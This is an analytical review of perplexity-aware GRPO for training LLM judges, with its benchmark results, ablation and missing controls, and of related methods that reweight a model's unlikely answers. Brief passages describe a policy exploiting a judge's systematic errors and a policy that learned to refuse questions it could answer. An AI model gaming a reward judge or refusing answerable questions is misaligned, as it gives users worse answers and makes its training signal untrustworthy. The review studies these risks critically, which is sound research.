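| Wrong, perplexity 1.5 | 2 (reject) | 0.75 (accept) |
| Wrong, perplexity 4 | 0.75 (reject) | 2 (accept) |

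A judge that prefers fluent answers tends to reject surprising correct solutions and accept predictable wrong ones. Perplexity-aware GRPO penalizes both mistakes less than ordinary GRPO does. It gives larger penalties for rejecting predictable correct solutions and accepting surprising wrong ones, mistakes that such a judge seldom makes.

### What the weights do to the verdict

It may seem odd to go easier on the very mistakes the method is meant to correct, but a right verdict and a mistaken one push in the same direction. Reinforcing an acceptance and penalising a rejection both make acceptance more likely. To see the combined effect, suppose that the verdict is a single choice and that the judge accepts a given solution with probability p. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average push toward the right verdict in ordinary GRPO is √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of the rewards. Bay and Yearick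 (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove this identity between disagreement and update size in general. The weights multiply the push by

(1 − p) × acceptance weight + p × rejection weight

which comes to 1.5 for the correct solution with perplexity 4 and 1.25 for the one with perplexity 1.5, when two in five critiques accept. Other acceptance rates give different multipliers:

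| Solution's perplexity | Critiques that accept | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80% | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 50% | 1.23 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.75 |

The multiplier is highest where the judge's verdicts follow perplexity, meaning it usually accepts a predictable solution or rejects a surprising one. The formula does not use the true label. If the judge accepts a predictable solution 80% of the time, the training update is 1.75 times as strong, toward acceptance if the solution is correct and toward rejection if it is wrong. The weights therefore make the judge learn the labels faster where its verdicts have followed fluency, rather than simply teaching it to distrust fluent solutions.

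This calculation is idealised. A real critique has hundreds of tokens, the update changes all of them, and the subgroup means differ between the two classes. The weighted advantages in the two examples also add up to about +3.1 and −3.1 instead of zero, which causes drift whenever the sampling and training probabilities differ.

### How far the exploration account holds

Tian and colleagues describe the weights as a way to make the judge explore counter-preference verdicts. This description fits the example with perplexity 4, but it hardly fits the one with perplexity 1.5, where the weights rightly make the judge less likely to try such a verdict again on that solution.

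Because the reward is graded, reweighting can even increase the penalty on a correct verdict when the solution is wrong. Suppose that two critiques of a predictable wrong solution reject it and quote the error exactly (1.7 each), one rejects it but quotes an unrelated step (0.7), and two accept it (0.1 each). The mean is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.72, so the advantages are +1.17, −0.22 and −1.06. With the weights from the table, they become +2.33, −0.44 and −0.79. The critique that quoted an unrelated step reached the right verdict against the judge's preference, but the weight doubled its penalty.

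The weights also don't change what the judge samples in the current step. If all five critiques of a correct solution reach the same verdict in the right format, every advantage is zero whatever the weight. A judge that accepts a solution, correct or wrong, 95% of the time will produce five acceptances in 77% of groups, compared with 33% if it accepts 80% of the time. The method therefore has the fewest nonzero advantages to scale where the judge's preference is strongest. When a solution's advantages are all zero, the method can affect how the judge treats it only through what the judge learns from other solutions.

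In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with exact rewards that are relevant to both halves of the method. They changed the advantages of the most and least likely tokens and measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its probability. Reinforcing unlikely tokens in correct answers raised entropy, while penalising unlikely tokens in wrong answers lowered it. By analogy, strengthening correct counter-preference verdicts should make a judge's critiques more varied, and penalising mistaken ones more heavily should make the critiques less varied.

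Scaling the rewards or penalties for whole answers had a different effect. Tang and colleagues found that heavier penalties on all wrong answers kept entropy higher, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) preserved diversity by scaling down the rewards for right answers. But those changes apply mostly to answers the policy already gives often. Perplexity-aware GRPO enlarges the penalties on rare verdicts, so the token results are probably more relevant, although neither paper trained a judge.

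### Averaging each class separately

The second component of the method, class-level loss aggregation, changes how the critiques combine into one update. Ordinary GRPO averages the loss over the whole batch. Tian and colleagues average it over critiques of correct solutions and over critiques of wrong solutions, leaving out critiques with zero loss, and then take the mean of the two averages:

loss = ½ × (mean nonzero loss, correct solutions) + ½ × (mean nonzero loss, wrong solutions)

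They aggregate the loss by class because the weights also compare critiques within a class. This also offsets an imbalance that the reward creates. Five critiques that all rightly accept a correct solution usually earn the same reward and so add nothing to the loss, but five that all rightly reject a wrong one can still contribute because their overlap scores can differ. Suppose a batch has 320 critiques of each class, and 120 of those for correct solutions and 240 of those for wrong solutions have a nonzero loss. In an ordinary average, wrong solutions would contribute twice as many terms. With class-level aggregation, each remaining critique of a correct solution has a share of 1/240 and each one of a wrong solution has a share of 1/480, so the classes count equally.

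In the printed formula, each critique's loss includes the drift penalty, which is rarely exactly zero once training is under way, so the filter would remove almost nothing. The paper's code builds on verl, an open-source library that treats the drift penalty as a separate term, so the filter probably checks only the part of the loss that depends on the advantage.

The formula averages over the tokens in each critique, so a long mistaken critique gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this as a bias toward long wrong answers and introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes both the averaging and the division by the standard deviation. Tian and colleagues use Dr. GRPO as a baseline but keep both steps in their own method.

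### The training runs

Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as judges, each for 400 steps with a batch size of 128. The batch size counts prompts, according to verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page, so each step covers 128 solutions and 640 critiques, and a full run goes through the training set about nine times. They sampled critiques at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

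The researchers saved the model every 50 steps and kept the version with the best average on OPS and ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors. They report results on the same two benchmarks. Choosing the best of eight versions on the test data inflates the scores somewhat, though this also applies to the GRPO baselines.

### Using the weights without true labels

If a developer applies these weights to a policy that writes answers, with a frozen judge supplying the reward and no answer key, they can't split the answers by true label or aggregate at the class level. Only two subgroups remain, accepted and rejected answers. Since the judge's verdict is now the reward, every accepted answer in a mixed group has a positive advantage, even if the judge was wrong to accept it.

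In the original method, all five critiques in a group concern one solution and share its perplexity. Here the five answers have different perplexities. The code would have to compute them under the judge, because the aim is to correct the judge's preference. If the accepted answers in a batch have a mean perplexity of 2, a correct answer at 3 gets a weight of 1.5 and a fluent wrong one at 1.5 gets 0.75. If both answers have an advantage of +1.22, weighting changes it to +1.84 for the correct one and +0.92 for the wrong one. The update still reinforces the wrong answer, because a positive weight can't change an advantage's sign.

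The policy can also change its own perplexity, whereas a judge in training can't change the solution it is given. An accepted answer with a perplexity of 6 would get a weight of 3, so the policy would learn fastest from the most improbable text that the judge still accepts. A cap on the weights would be a minimum precaution.

A more basic difficulty is that the formulas may shift weight in the wrong direction. Without labels, a sensible weight would reflect how likely the verdict is to be right. For example, a judge might have an FPR of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.1 on predictable answers, and an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3 on surprising ones. If 40% of both kinds are correct, an accepted answer is right 50% of the time when it is predictable and 70% when it is surprising, which supports giving the surprising one more weight. But predictable answers are more often correct. If 70% of them and 40%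 of the surprising ones are correct, an accepted answer is right 78% of the time when it is predictable and 70% when it is surprising, so the predictable one deserves more weight even though the judge is biased in its favour.

A developer would therefore need some labelled answers to measure error rates and accuracy at different levels of perplexity. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) set aside 20% of their data, about 1,500 GSM8K problems, to estimate a judge's overall FPR and FNR. They made the wrong solutions by altering numbers in correct ones. That keeps the wording almost unchanged, so such a set would show little about how errors vary with fluency. The developer would need wrong answers that the policy wrote itself, and new ones as the policy changes.

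The policy's most common answer could also serve as the label. Gupta and Joshi report that, at the start of one run using such majority labels, only 37% of the labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers seldom matched a wrong majority. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. A fluent mistake that the policy makes often is likely to become the majority answer, and the weights would then treat it as correct. In one study that the survey covers, using true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose which problems to label instead of picking them at random.

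When labels are limited, it may be simpler to use perplexity-aware GRPO for its original purpose, training the judge on labelled solutions, then freeze the judge and use it to score the policy's answers. Tian and colleagues did not train a policy on their judges' scores.

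## Perplexity-aware GRPO: results, ablation and accuracy trade-offs

Perplexity-aware GRPO produced the most accurate judge for all three base models, but its lead over the next-best method was only 2.7 percentage points for Qwen2, 1.2 for Llama and 0.4 for Mistral. Its judges accept more correct solutions than judges trained by ordinary GRPO, but also more wrong ones. It is harder to tell whether they have a weaker preference for fluent text, because Tian and colleagues report the judges' error rates by the model that wrote the solution and not by the solution's perplexity.

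### Accuracy on OPS

The comparison includes GRPO, Dr. GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, in which the judge learns to imitate critiques based on GPT-4o's step-by-step annotations. At test time each judge wrote one critique per solution, always choosing the most likely next token. The FPR and FNR below are averages over the three sources of solutions in the OPS benchmark. Mean absolute BI is the average of the absolute value of BI over the same sources. All figures are percentages.

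| Judge | Training | FPR | FNR | Mean absolute BI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | None | 52.5 | 18.1 | 34.39 | 64.71 |
| Qwen2 | Supervised | 28.9 | 33.1 | 17.78 | 69.00 |
| Qwen2 | GRPO | 7.6 | 42.9 | 35.24 | 74.76 |
| Qwen2 | Dr. GRPO | 8.0 | 37.7 | 29.63 | 77.14 |
| Qwen2 | Perplexity-aware GRPO | 11.6 | 28.8 | 17.14 | 79.79 |
| Llama | None | 36.6 | 35.2 | 21.70 | 64.07 |
| Llama | Supervised | 24.1 | 32.9 | 17.67 | 71.48 |
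| Llama | GRPO | 6.1 | 42.8 | 36.61 | 75.56 |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 7.3 | 39.3 | 31.96 | 76.72 |
| Llama | Perplexity-aware GRPO | 13.7 | 30.5 | 16.83 | 77.94 |
| Mistral | None | 89.9 | 5.3 | 84.65 | 52.38 |
| Mistral | Supervised | 29.7 | 33.7 | 13.65 | 68.31 |
| Mistral | GRPO | 15.2 | 47.9 | 32.70 | 68.41 |
| Mistral | Dr. GRPO | 12.8 | 53.4 | 40.64 | 66.88 |
| Mistral | Perplexity-aware GRPO | 18.8 | 43.5 | 24.66 | 68.83 |

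On the benchmark's 1,890 solutions, perplexity-aware GRPO gives 95 more correct verdicts than GRPO for Qwen2, 45 more for Llama and 8 more for Mistral. An accuracy near 80% on that many solutions has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 1.3 points if their errors are independent. The errors are not quite independent, because all the judges saw the same solutions, which makes the differences more reliable than this estimate implies, and because the solutions come in triples that share a problem and an answer, which makes the differences less reliable. As a rough guide, Qwen2's gain over GRPO is clearly larger than sampling error, its gain over Dr. GRPO and Llama's gain over GRPO probably are, and Mistral's gain is not.

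The method also did worse than the baselines in some comparisons. With it, the Mistral judge was right about 69.7% of Llama's solutions, compared with 70.6% after standard GRPO and 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning. On Mistral's own solutions it scored 67.1%, a point below supervised fine-tuning, which also gave the Mistral judge a much lower mean absolute BI. Tian and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning depends on how good the judge is at the start. Mistral's initial accuracy was near chance, and it accepted about nine in ten solutions whether they were right or wrong. At that rate, 59% of groups of five critiques would contain five identical verdicts, in which case the weights often have no effect.

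GRPO left Qwen2's mean absolute BI almost unchanged (34.39 before, 35.24 after) but reversed the direction of its bias. Before training, Qwen2 accepted about half of the wrong solutions and rejected few correct ones; afterward, it rejected 43% of correct solutions. Every judge had a negative BI on every source after any of the three kinds of reinforcement learning. The imbalance that perplexity-aware GRPO reduces on this benchmark is therefore excessive strictness, much of which ordinary GRPO created, rather than the leniency toward fluent mistakes that motivated the method.

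### More correct answers accepted, and more wrong ones

Half of the OPS solutions are correct, so accuracy is 1 − (FPR + FNR)/2, and a judge gains accuracy whenever its FNR falls by more than its FPR rises. The improvement over GRPO comes from this difference. For Qwen2, FNR fell by 14.1 points and FPR rose by 4.0. For Llama, FNR fell by 12.3 points and FPR rose by 7.5, and for Mistral the changes were 4.4 and 3.6.

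The fall in FNR and the rise in FPR were closest in size when the Llama judge assessed Llama's own solutions. FNR fell from 39.68% to 26.67%, while FPR rose from 6.98% to 18.10%. Out of 315 correct and 315 wrong solutions, the judge accepted 41 more correct ones and 35 more wrong ones, a net gain of six correct verdicts.

The size of the gain depends on the benchmark's even split. If a share a of the solutions is correct, then

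change in accuracy = a × (fall in FNR) − (1 − a) × (rise in FPR)

At the average error rates above, the Llama judge trained by perplexity-aware GRPO is more accurate than the GRPO judge only if more than 38% of the solutions are correct. The threshold is 22% for Qwen2 and 45% for Mistral. On hard problems that a policy mostly gets wrong, the stricter GRPO judge can therefore be more accurate.

False positives matter even more if the judge later supplies a training reward. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are correct. The Llama judge trained with GRPO would accept about 115 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, so 30% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. The judge trained with perplexity-aware GRPO would accept 139 correct answers and 109 wrong ones, raising that share to 44%. If half of the policy's answers were correct, the shares would be 10% and 16%.

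False negatives are also harmful. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a policy trained with the strict judge learned to refuse questions it could answer. The new Llama judge has a slightly larger gap between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers, which is Gupta and Joshi's J (0.56 compared with 0.51). It would therefore provide the better signal if its errors were random, but a policy can exploit systematic errors.

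The Llama judge accepted 71 more wrong solutions than the GRPO judge, of which 35 came from Llama, 25 from Qwen2 and 11 from Mistral. This is a concern for a developer who uses the judge to train a Llama policy, because its false positives increased most on Llama's solutions.

### Better judgement or a lower threshold

A judge can raise its FPR and lower its FNR by becoming less strict, without getting better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones. The GRPO judges were so strict that leniency alone would have improved their accuracy on a balanced benchmark. It is therefore useful to estimate how much of the gain remains after controlling for strictness.

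Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for this kind of problem, offers a rough method. Assume that a judge has an internal level of confidence in each solution, that confidence follows one bell curve for correct solutions and another of equal width for wrong ones, and that the judge accepts everything above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

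d′ = z(1 − FNR) − z(FPR)

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes FPR and FNR but not d′. With the threshold halfway between the two curves, the judge's accuracy on a balanced benchmark would be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below d′/2.

For Qwen2 after GRPO, the average FPR and FNR give a d′ of 0.18 + 1.43 = 1.61 and an estimated best accuracy of 79.0%. The same calculation gives these estimates for the other judges.

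| Judge | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Perplexity-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 79.0 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama | 80.6 | 80.6 | 78.9 |
| Mistral | 70.5 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

On this estimate, perplexity-aware GRPO made Qwen2 somewhat better at separating correct from wrong solutions than GRPO did, but hardly better than Dr. GRPO did. A more lenient threshold would produce most of Qwen2's five-point gain over GRPO, and all of the gain for Llama and Mistral. The Llama judge may even have become slightly worse at separating correct from wrong solutions.

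The bell curves are an assumption, and differences of one or two points in this table are close to the sampling error. But a developer could check the result with little compute. They could sample five critiques from the GRPO judge instead of one and accept the solution if, say, two of the five accept it, choosing the cut-off on separate labelled solutions. If this did as well as perplexity-aware GRPO, there would be little reason to change the training.

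### Locating errors on ProcessBench

On ProcessBench, the judge must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the errors, so its labels don't depend on the learned models that labelled the training data. The score is an F1, the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on wrong and correct solutions. The table gives the average over the benchmark's four parts, which range from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad mathematics.

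| Judge | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Perplexity-aware GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 26.55 | 24.64 | 37.95 | 40.24 | 42.24 |
| Llama | 15.28 | 27.71 | 38.91 | 40.43 | 42.56 |
| Mistral | 13.70 | 21.19 | 27.09 | 28.08 | 28.45 |

Perplexity-aware GRPO has the best average for each model, ahead of Dr. GRPO by 2.0, 2.1 and 0.4 points. Supervised fine-tuning did far worse here than on OPS and even lowered Qwen2's score. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting accurate step-by-step annotations on a large scale.

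Tian and colleagues count 11 wins in 15 comparisons, but three of those are the averages. Over the 12 separate results, the method won eight and lost four:

| Judge | Part of ProcessBench | Perplexity-aware GRPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Omni-MATH | 36.68 | 38.69 (Dr. GRPO) |
| Llama | MATH | 41.32 | 43.38 (GRPO) |
| Mistral | MATH | 35.57 | 37.64 (Dr. GRPO) |
| Mistral | OlympiadBench | 28.48 | 32.08 (Dr. GRPO) |

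The paper attributes the better averages to GRPO and Dr. GRPO overfitting to MATH, the source of the training problems. This fits the results for Llama, where GRPO was 2 points ahead on MATH but 8.6 points behind on OlympiadBench. It fits the other two models less well. With Qwen2, Dr. GRPO was slightly behind on MATH and ahead on the unfamiliar Omni-MATH, and with Mistral it was ahead on both MATH and OlympiadBench.

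For the same average accuracy, a harmonic mean is also higher when accuracy is similar on both classes. A judge that gets 90% of one class and 30% of the other right has an F1 of 45, while one that gets 60% of each right has an F1 of 60. Part of the gain could therefore come from less strict judging here too. The published scores don't separate the two classes, so the estimate of d′ can't be repeated for this benchmark. Better labelling of the first error would also raise the score, and the weights might help with that because they more strongly reinforce critiques that find the error in a predictable wrong solution.

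### Is the fluency preference weaker?

Tian and colleagues treat the fall in mean absolute BI as evidence that the method corrects the judges' preference, but this measure can also fall when a judge becomes more lenient toward every solution, however fluent. A better measure is how much BI differs between predictable and surprising solutions, because a judge with a fluency preference treats the two differently.

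The published figures allow an approximation. Mistral's solutions were probably less predictable to the Qwen2 and Llama judges than the other solutions, so a judge with a strong fluency preference should have a much lower BI on them. The spread in the next table is the highest BI among the three sources minus the lowest.

| Judge | Before training | Supervised | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Perplexity-aware GRPO |
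|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 63.5 | 49.2 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama | 48.3 | 47.6 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 20.3 |
| Mistral | 5.4 | 37.8 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 14.0 |

For Qwen2, the spread narrowed from 28.9 after GRPO to 18.4 after perplexity-aware GRPO, as expected if its preference had weakened. For Llama, it nearly doubled, from 10.5 to 20.3, even though mean absolute BI fell by more than half. The Llama judge became more lenient toward all three sources, but its BI rose by 24 points on its own solutions, 21 on Qwen2's and 14 on Mistral's. The share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 7.0% to 18.1% for its own and from 5.1% to 8.6% for Mistral's.

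When a very strict judge becomes more lenient, the differences between sources in its error rates can be expected to widen somewhat, because rates close to zero leave little room for differences. The bell-curve model can correct for this by estimating the judge's threshold for each source in standard deviations. As with the error rates, the gap between the strictest and most lenient thresholds widens for Llama, doubling from 0.19 to 0.38, and narrows for Qwen2, from 0.59 to 0.40.

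The spread can also be misleadingly small when a judge accepts nearly everything, because BI then has little room to vary. This is why the Mistral judge's spread was only 5.4 before training. Another problem is that a solution's source is only a proxy for its perplexity. Llama's solutions, for example, vary in predictability, so a judge could have the same BI on all three sources and still favour the more fluent solutions within each. A judge could also be stricter with Mistral's solutions for reasons unrelated to fluency, such as their layout or how visible their mistakes are.

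One result in the paper uses perplexity directly. Tian and colleagues divided solutions into low-, medium- and high-perplexity groups and plotted the share of "correct" and "wrong" verdicts in each group during training. With ordinary GRPO, the judge called high-perplexity solutions correct least often and low-perplexity solutions wrong least often. With the perplexity weights, the three groups' curves were closer together.

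This is the best available evidence that the weights change the judge's behaviour in the intended direction. However, the curves show how often the judge gave each verdict, not how often the verdicts were right. If predictable solutions were correct more often, even a perfect judge's curves would lie apart, so curves that lie closer together could mean that the judge is less biased or that it has lost some useful information. The verdicts also come from training, so the curves don't show whether the change holds for new problems.

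### The ablation

Tian and colleagues tested the method's two components, the perplexity weights and class-level loss aggregation, by removing each separately and then both for Qwen2 on OPS. The table gives results for the full method, the version without class-level aggregation, and the version without either component, which is ordinary GRPO.

| Measure | Full method | Without class-level aggregation | Without both |
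|---|---|---|---|
| BI on Llama's solutions | −13.33 | −20.32 | −31.11 |
| BI on Mistral's solutions | −28.25 | −37.46 | −51.75 |
| BI on Qwen2's own solutions | −9.84 | −14.60 | −22.86 |
| Mean absolute BI | 17.14 | 24.13 | 35.24 |
| Spread of BI | 18.4 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| Average FPR | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Average FNR | 28.8 | 33.5 | 42.9 |
| Accuracy | 79.79 | 78.52 | 74.76 |

The perplexity weights alone raise accuracy by 3.8 points over GRPO, and adding class-level aggregation to them raises it by another 1.3 points overall. That extra gain is 24 verdicts out of 1,890, about the size of the sampling error. The aggregation raises accuracy from 76.5% to 80.2% on Mistral's solutions and from 76.8% to 80.2% on Qwen2's own, but lowers it from 82.2% to 79.1% on Llama's.

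In the remaining variant, the researchers kept class-level aggregation and removed the weights. They report a significant drop in accuracy, "even though it noticeably reduces |BI|". Accuracy was lowest with neither component, so this variant scored between GRPO's 74.76 and the 78.52 achieved with the weights alone.

A judge can have both a lower absolute BI and a lower accuracy because BI depends on the difference between FPR and FNR, while accuracy depends on their sum. A hypothetical judge with an FPR of 18% and an FNR of 28% would have an absolute BI of 10, which is better than the full method's 17.14, but an accuracy of 77%, which is worse. It would reject about as many correct solutions as the full method's judge but accept more wrong ones, and those extra mistakes would lower its absolute BI.

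Class-level aggregation can plausibly have this effect because it gives the two classes equal influence on the update. This should bring the two error rates closer together, but it doesn't give the judge any new information about which solutions are correct.

The d′ estimates also suggest that, for Qwen2, the weights improve judgement while class-level aggregation mostly changes strictness. Adding only the weights to GRPO raises d′ from 1.61 to 1.74, and adding the aggregation as well raises it only to 1.75. However, Dr. GRPO reaches 1.72 with neither component, and Tian and colleagues did not combine it with the weights to test whether the two improvements add up.

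The result also weakens the case for using absolute BI to measure success. Adding the weights to ordinary GRPO lowered absolute BI from 35.24 to 24.13, but adding them to GRPO with class-level aggregation raised it. Unless the weights reduce the fluency preference in one setting and increase it in the other, something else must be affecting absolute BI, most likely overall strictness.

### Missing controls

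According to the paper, the weights help because perplexity balances the judge's exploration. The ablation shows only that training Qwen2 with these weights worked better than training it without them. The weights also strengthen many updates, by a factor of up to 1.75 in the previous section's worked examples, and make the size of the updates more variable. Either effect could improve a judge for reasons unrelated to fluency.

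A run with shuffled weights would test this. It would compute the same weights but assign them at random among the critiques in each subgroup, which would preserve their distribution but break their link with perplexity. If accuracy stayed near 79%, perplexity would not be the cause. A second, simpler run would multiply all advantages by one constant, or raise the learning rate, to match the average size of the weighted updates.

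Length needs a separate control because weighting by perplexity may partly amount to weighting by length. One unexpected expression can give a short solution a high perplexity. Replacing perplexity in the formulas with the solution's token count, and in a second run with the inverse of that count, would show whether a quantity that is easier to compute works as well. The developer could also try a weight that depends only on which model wrote the solution. If that worked equally well, the judge would be learning to treat Mistral's solutions differently, and what it learned might not carry over to text from a fourth model.

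Tian and colleagues could test this most directly, and without further training, by repeating their original analysis of BI by perplexity group on the finished judges. They would use the starting model's perplexities to keep the groups the same. A flatter slope after perplexity-aware GRPO than after ordinary GRPO would be evidence of a weaker fluency preference, especially if it also appeared among solutions by a single author. Llama would be the most informative case because its mean absolute BI and its spread support different conclusions.

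Each method also has only one score per base model, without repeat runs or error bars. The ablation covers only Qwen2, the model on which the method gained most, and Llama might have produced a different result, given that its d′ fell. Choosing checkpoints on the test benchmarks adds to the uncertainty. If a method's score varied independently between checkpoints with a standard deviation of one point, the best of eight would on average be 1.4 points above the method's typical score. This selection favours methods whose scores fluctuate more, and weights without an upper limit could well make training less steady. A 1.4-point gain would not explain the method's lead over GRPO on Qwen2, but it is larger than the lead over Dr. GRPO on Llama and more than three times the lead over GRPO on Mistral.

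## Weighting a model's own answers by how unlikely they are

Perplexity-aware GRPO weights a judge's critiques, but a larger family of methods weights the policy's own answers by how likely the policy was to write them. Most of these methods were developed with exact checkers, to counter the optimiser's bias toward likely answers rather than a judge's. Weights that favour unlikely answers are also an obvious remedy for a judge that favours likely ones, so the methods' benefits and drawbacks are relevant here.

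### Rank bias in GRPO

*Rewarding the Unlikely* documents the optimiser's bias toward already likely answers in theorem proving. The policy, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, writes proofs in Lean, which checks them, so a wrong proof never earns a reward. The researchers trained it with ordinary GRPO and measured pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled proofs is valid. Training clearly raised pass@N for N up to 16, but for the largest values of N, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original model.

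The researchers then took the first 800 training problems and ranked the 32 proofs for each from most to least likely under the starting model. For each rank, they computed the share of valid proofs that had become more likely by the end of training. This share fell steeply with rank, and the lowest-ranked valid proofs almost never became more likely.

This rank bias explains the loss at large N. If a model solves a problem with probability p, pass@N is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Raising p by a fifth from 1/512 adds only 0.0004 to pass@1 but 0.07 to pass@512. Raising it by a fifth from 1/2 adds 0.10 to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@512. Success over many samples therefore depends on the rare valid proofs that GRPO does little to reinforce.

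*Rewarding the Unlikely* attributes the bias to the optimiser, but sampling may be enough to produce it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that an answer with probability p appears K × p times on average among K rollouts, so likely answers get more of each update. In that paper's toy experiment, the correct answers started equally likely, and GRPO strengthened whichever it happened to sample most until the policy collapsed onto it.

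A correct answer can even lose probability this way. Suppose a policy has a separate adjustable score for each answer. Two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.02, and a wrong answer has 0.28, so the mean reward is 0.72. An average update changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the mean reward), which gives +0.196 for A, +0.006 for B and −0.202 for the wrong answer. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the log-probabilities change in the proportions +0.12, −0.08 and −0.28. B loses probability despite its positive advantage because A's score rises so much more. In a language model all answers share the same weights, so the changes don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports the same bias in a two-layer network that chooses among 128 actions.

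The number of rollouts matters too. *F-GRPO* (2026) tracked correct solutions that were rare under the starting model. GRPO moved away from them least with 2 rollouts per question, more with 32, and most with 8, a common choice.

### The unlikeliness reward

The remedy in *Rewarding the Unlikely* is to reduce the reward for valid proofs that are already likely:

reward = R × (1 − β × (G − rank) / G)

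R is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one, G is the number of rollouts, and β is 0.25. The rank runs from 1 for the most likely rollout to G for the least likely. The paper also describes the most likely rollout as rank 0, which would lower every factor slightly. The table applies the formula to five rollouts.

| Rank | Proof | Ordinary reward | Advantage | Unlikeliness reward | Advantage |
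|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (likeliest) | Valid | 1 | +1.22 | 0.80 | +0.99 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Invalid | 0 | −0.82 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 5 | Valid | 1 | +1.22 | 1.00 | +1.44 |

The code applies the penalty before comparing the rollouts, so the advantages still sum to zero, unlike advantages that are reweighted afterwards. The ranking uses the probability of the whole proof, which tends to be lower for longer proofs, so the method probably also favours longer ones.

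The training code skips groups in which every proof is valid or every proof is invalid, since the ranks alone would otherwise determine the update. According to the paper, validity therefore still decides the direction of every update, but with 32 rollouts some valid proofs can get negative advantages. If 31 proofs are valid and the one at rank 16 is not, the mean reward is 0.85, and the twelve likeliest valid proofs fall below it. This could be one reason the method slightly lowers pass@1. It could also help explain why, in one run, the number of different proofs first fell and then recovered.

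The paper's second remedy is to make several optimisation passes over each batch. The first pass pushes the likely proofs up to GRPO's clipping limit, where they stop contributing, so later passes act mostly on the rare ones. Each pass takes about 70 seconds, on top of about 120 seconds for sampling and checking the proofs. Training became unstable with four passes.

### Results in theorem proving

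The researchers trained on 9,600 problems and counted a problem as solved if any of its 32 proofs was valid. Each problem appeared only once, so the policy had not trained on it before trying to solve it.

| Training | Passes | Drift penalty β | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7,707 |
| Default GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two passes | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three passes | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
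| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward, two passes | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

Training with the unlikeliness reward led the model to solve 163 more problems than default GRPO, and using a second pass instead led it to solve 148 more, so the two remedies worked about equally well. On 200 held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially raised the success rate when the model had many attempts at each theorem, but slightly lowered it when the model had only one or two.

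However, every other variant also had a drift penalty five times as strong as default GRPO's. The researchers tested this change alone in a separate run. It stopped the decline at large N but did not substantially improve on the untrained model, and the rarest valid proofs still did not become more likely. The stronger penalty therefore can't account for the whole effect. But the paper gives this run's success rates only for the held-out theorems, so it is unclear how many of the 163 extra problems are due to the penalty.

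In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the version with two passes and the unlikeliness reward performed about as well as DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained prover. It solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 samples, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's prover and 83.1% for the starting model. On the miniF2F benchmark, it solved 50.6%, compared with 51.2% for DeepSeek's prover and 49.2% for the starting model.

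### A bonus for surprising answers

The capped bonus of Dai and colleagues uses perplexity instead of ranks. In full, the reward for an answer is

r + ω × min( |r| / κ, α × average negative log-probability per token )

where r is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, κ is 3, α is 1, and ω is a weight that falls during training. With these settings, the bonus reaches its cap of a third of the reward at a perplexity of only 1.40, and more surprising answers get no more than that.

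Their theorem compares two answers to the same question that are both right or both wrong. In one idealised update, the log-probability of the more surprising answer rises at least as much as the other's, or falls no more. The proof applies the closed form for the best policy under a drift penalty to a single step. Each log-probability then changes by a multiple of the reward minus a constant shared by all answers, so the two changes can differ only because of the bonuses. The theorem does not guarantee that accuracy improves, and the weighting favours surprising wrong answers over predictable wrong ones.

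With Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% with GRPO to 50.6%. Accuracy hardly changed on MATH (87.3% to 87.7%) but rose from 63.6% to 67.8% on AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the share of problems solved within 16 samples rose from 41.9% to 48.5%, though that year's AIME has only 30 problems.

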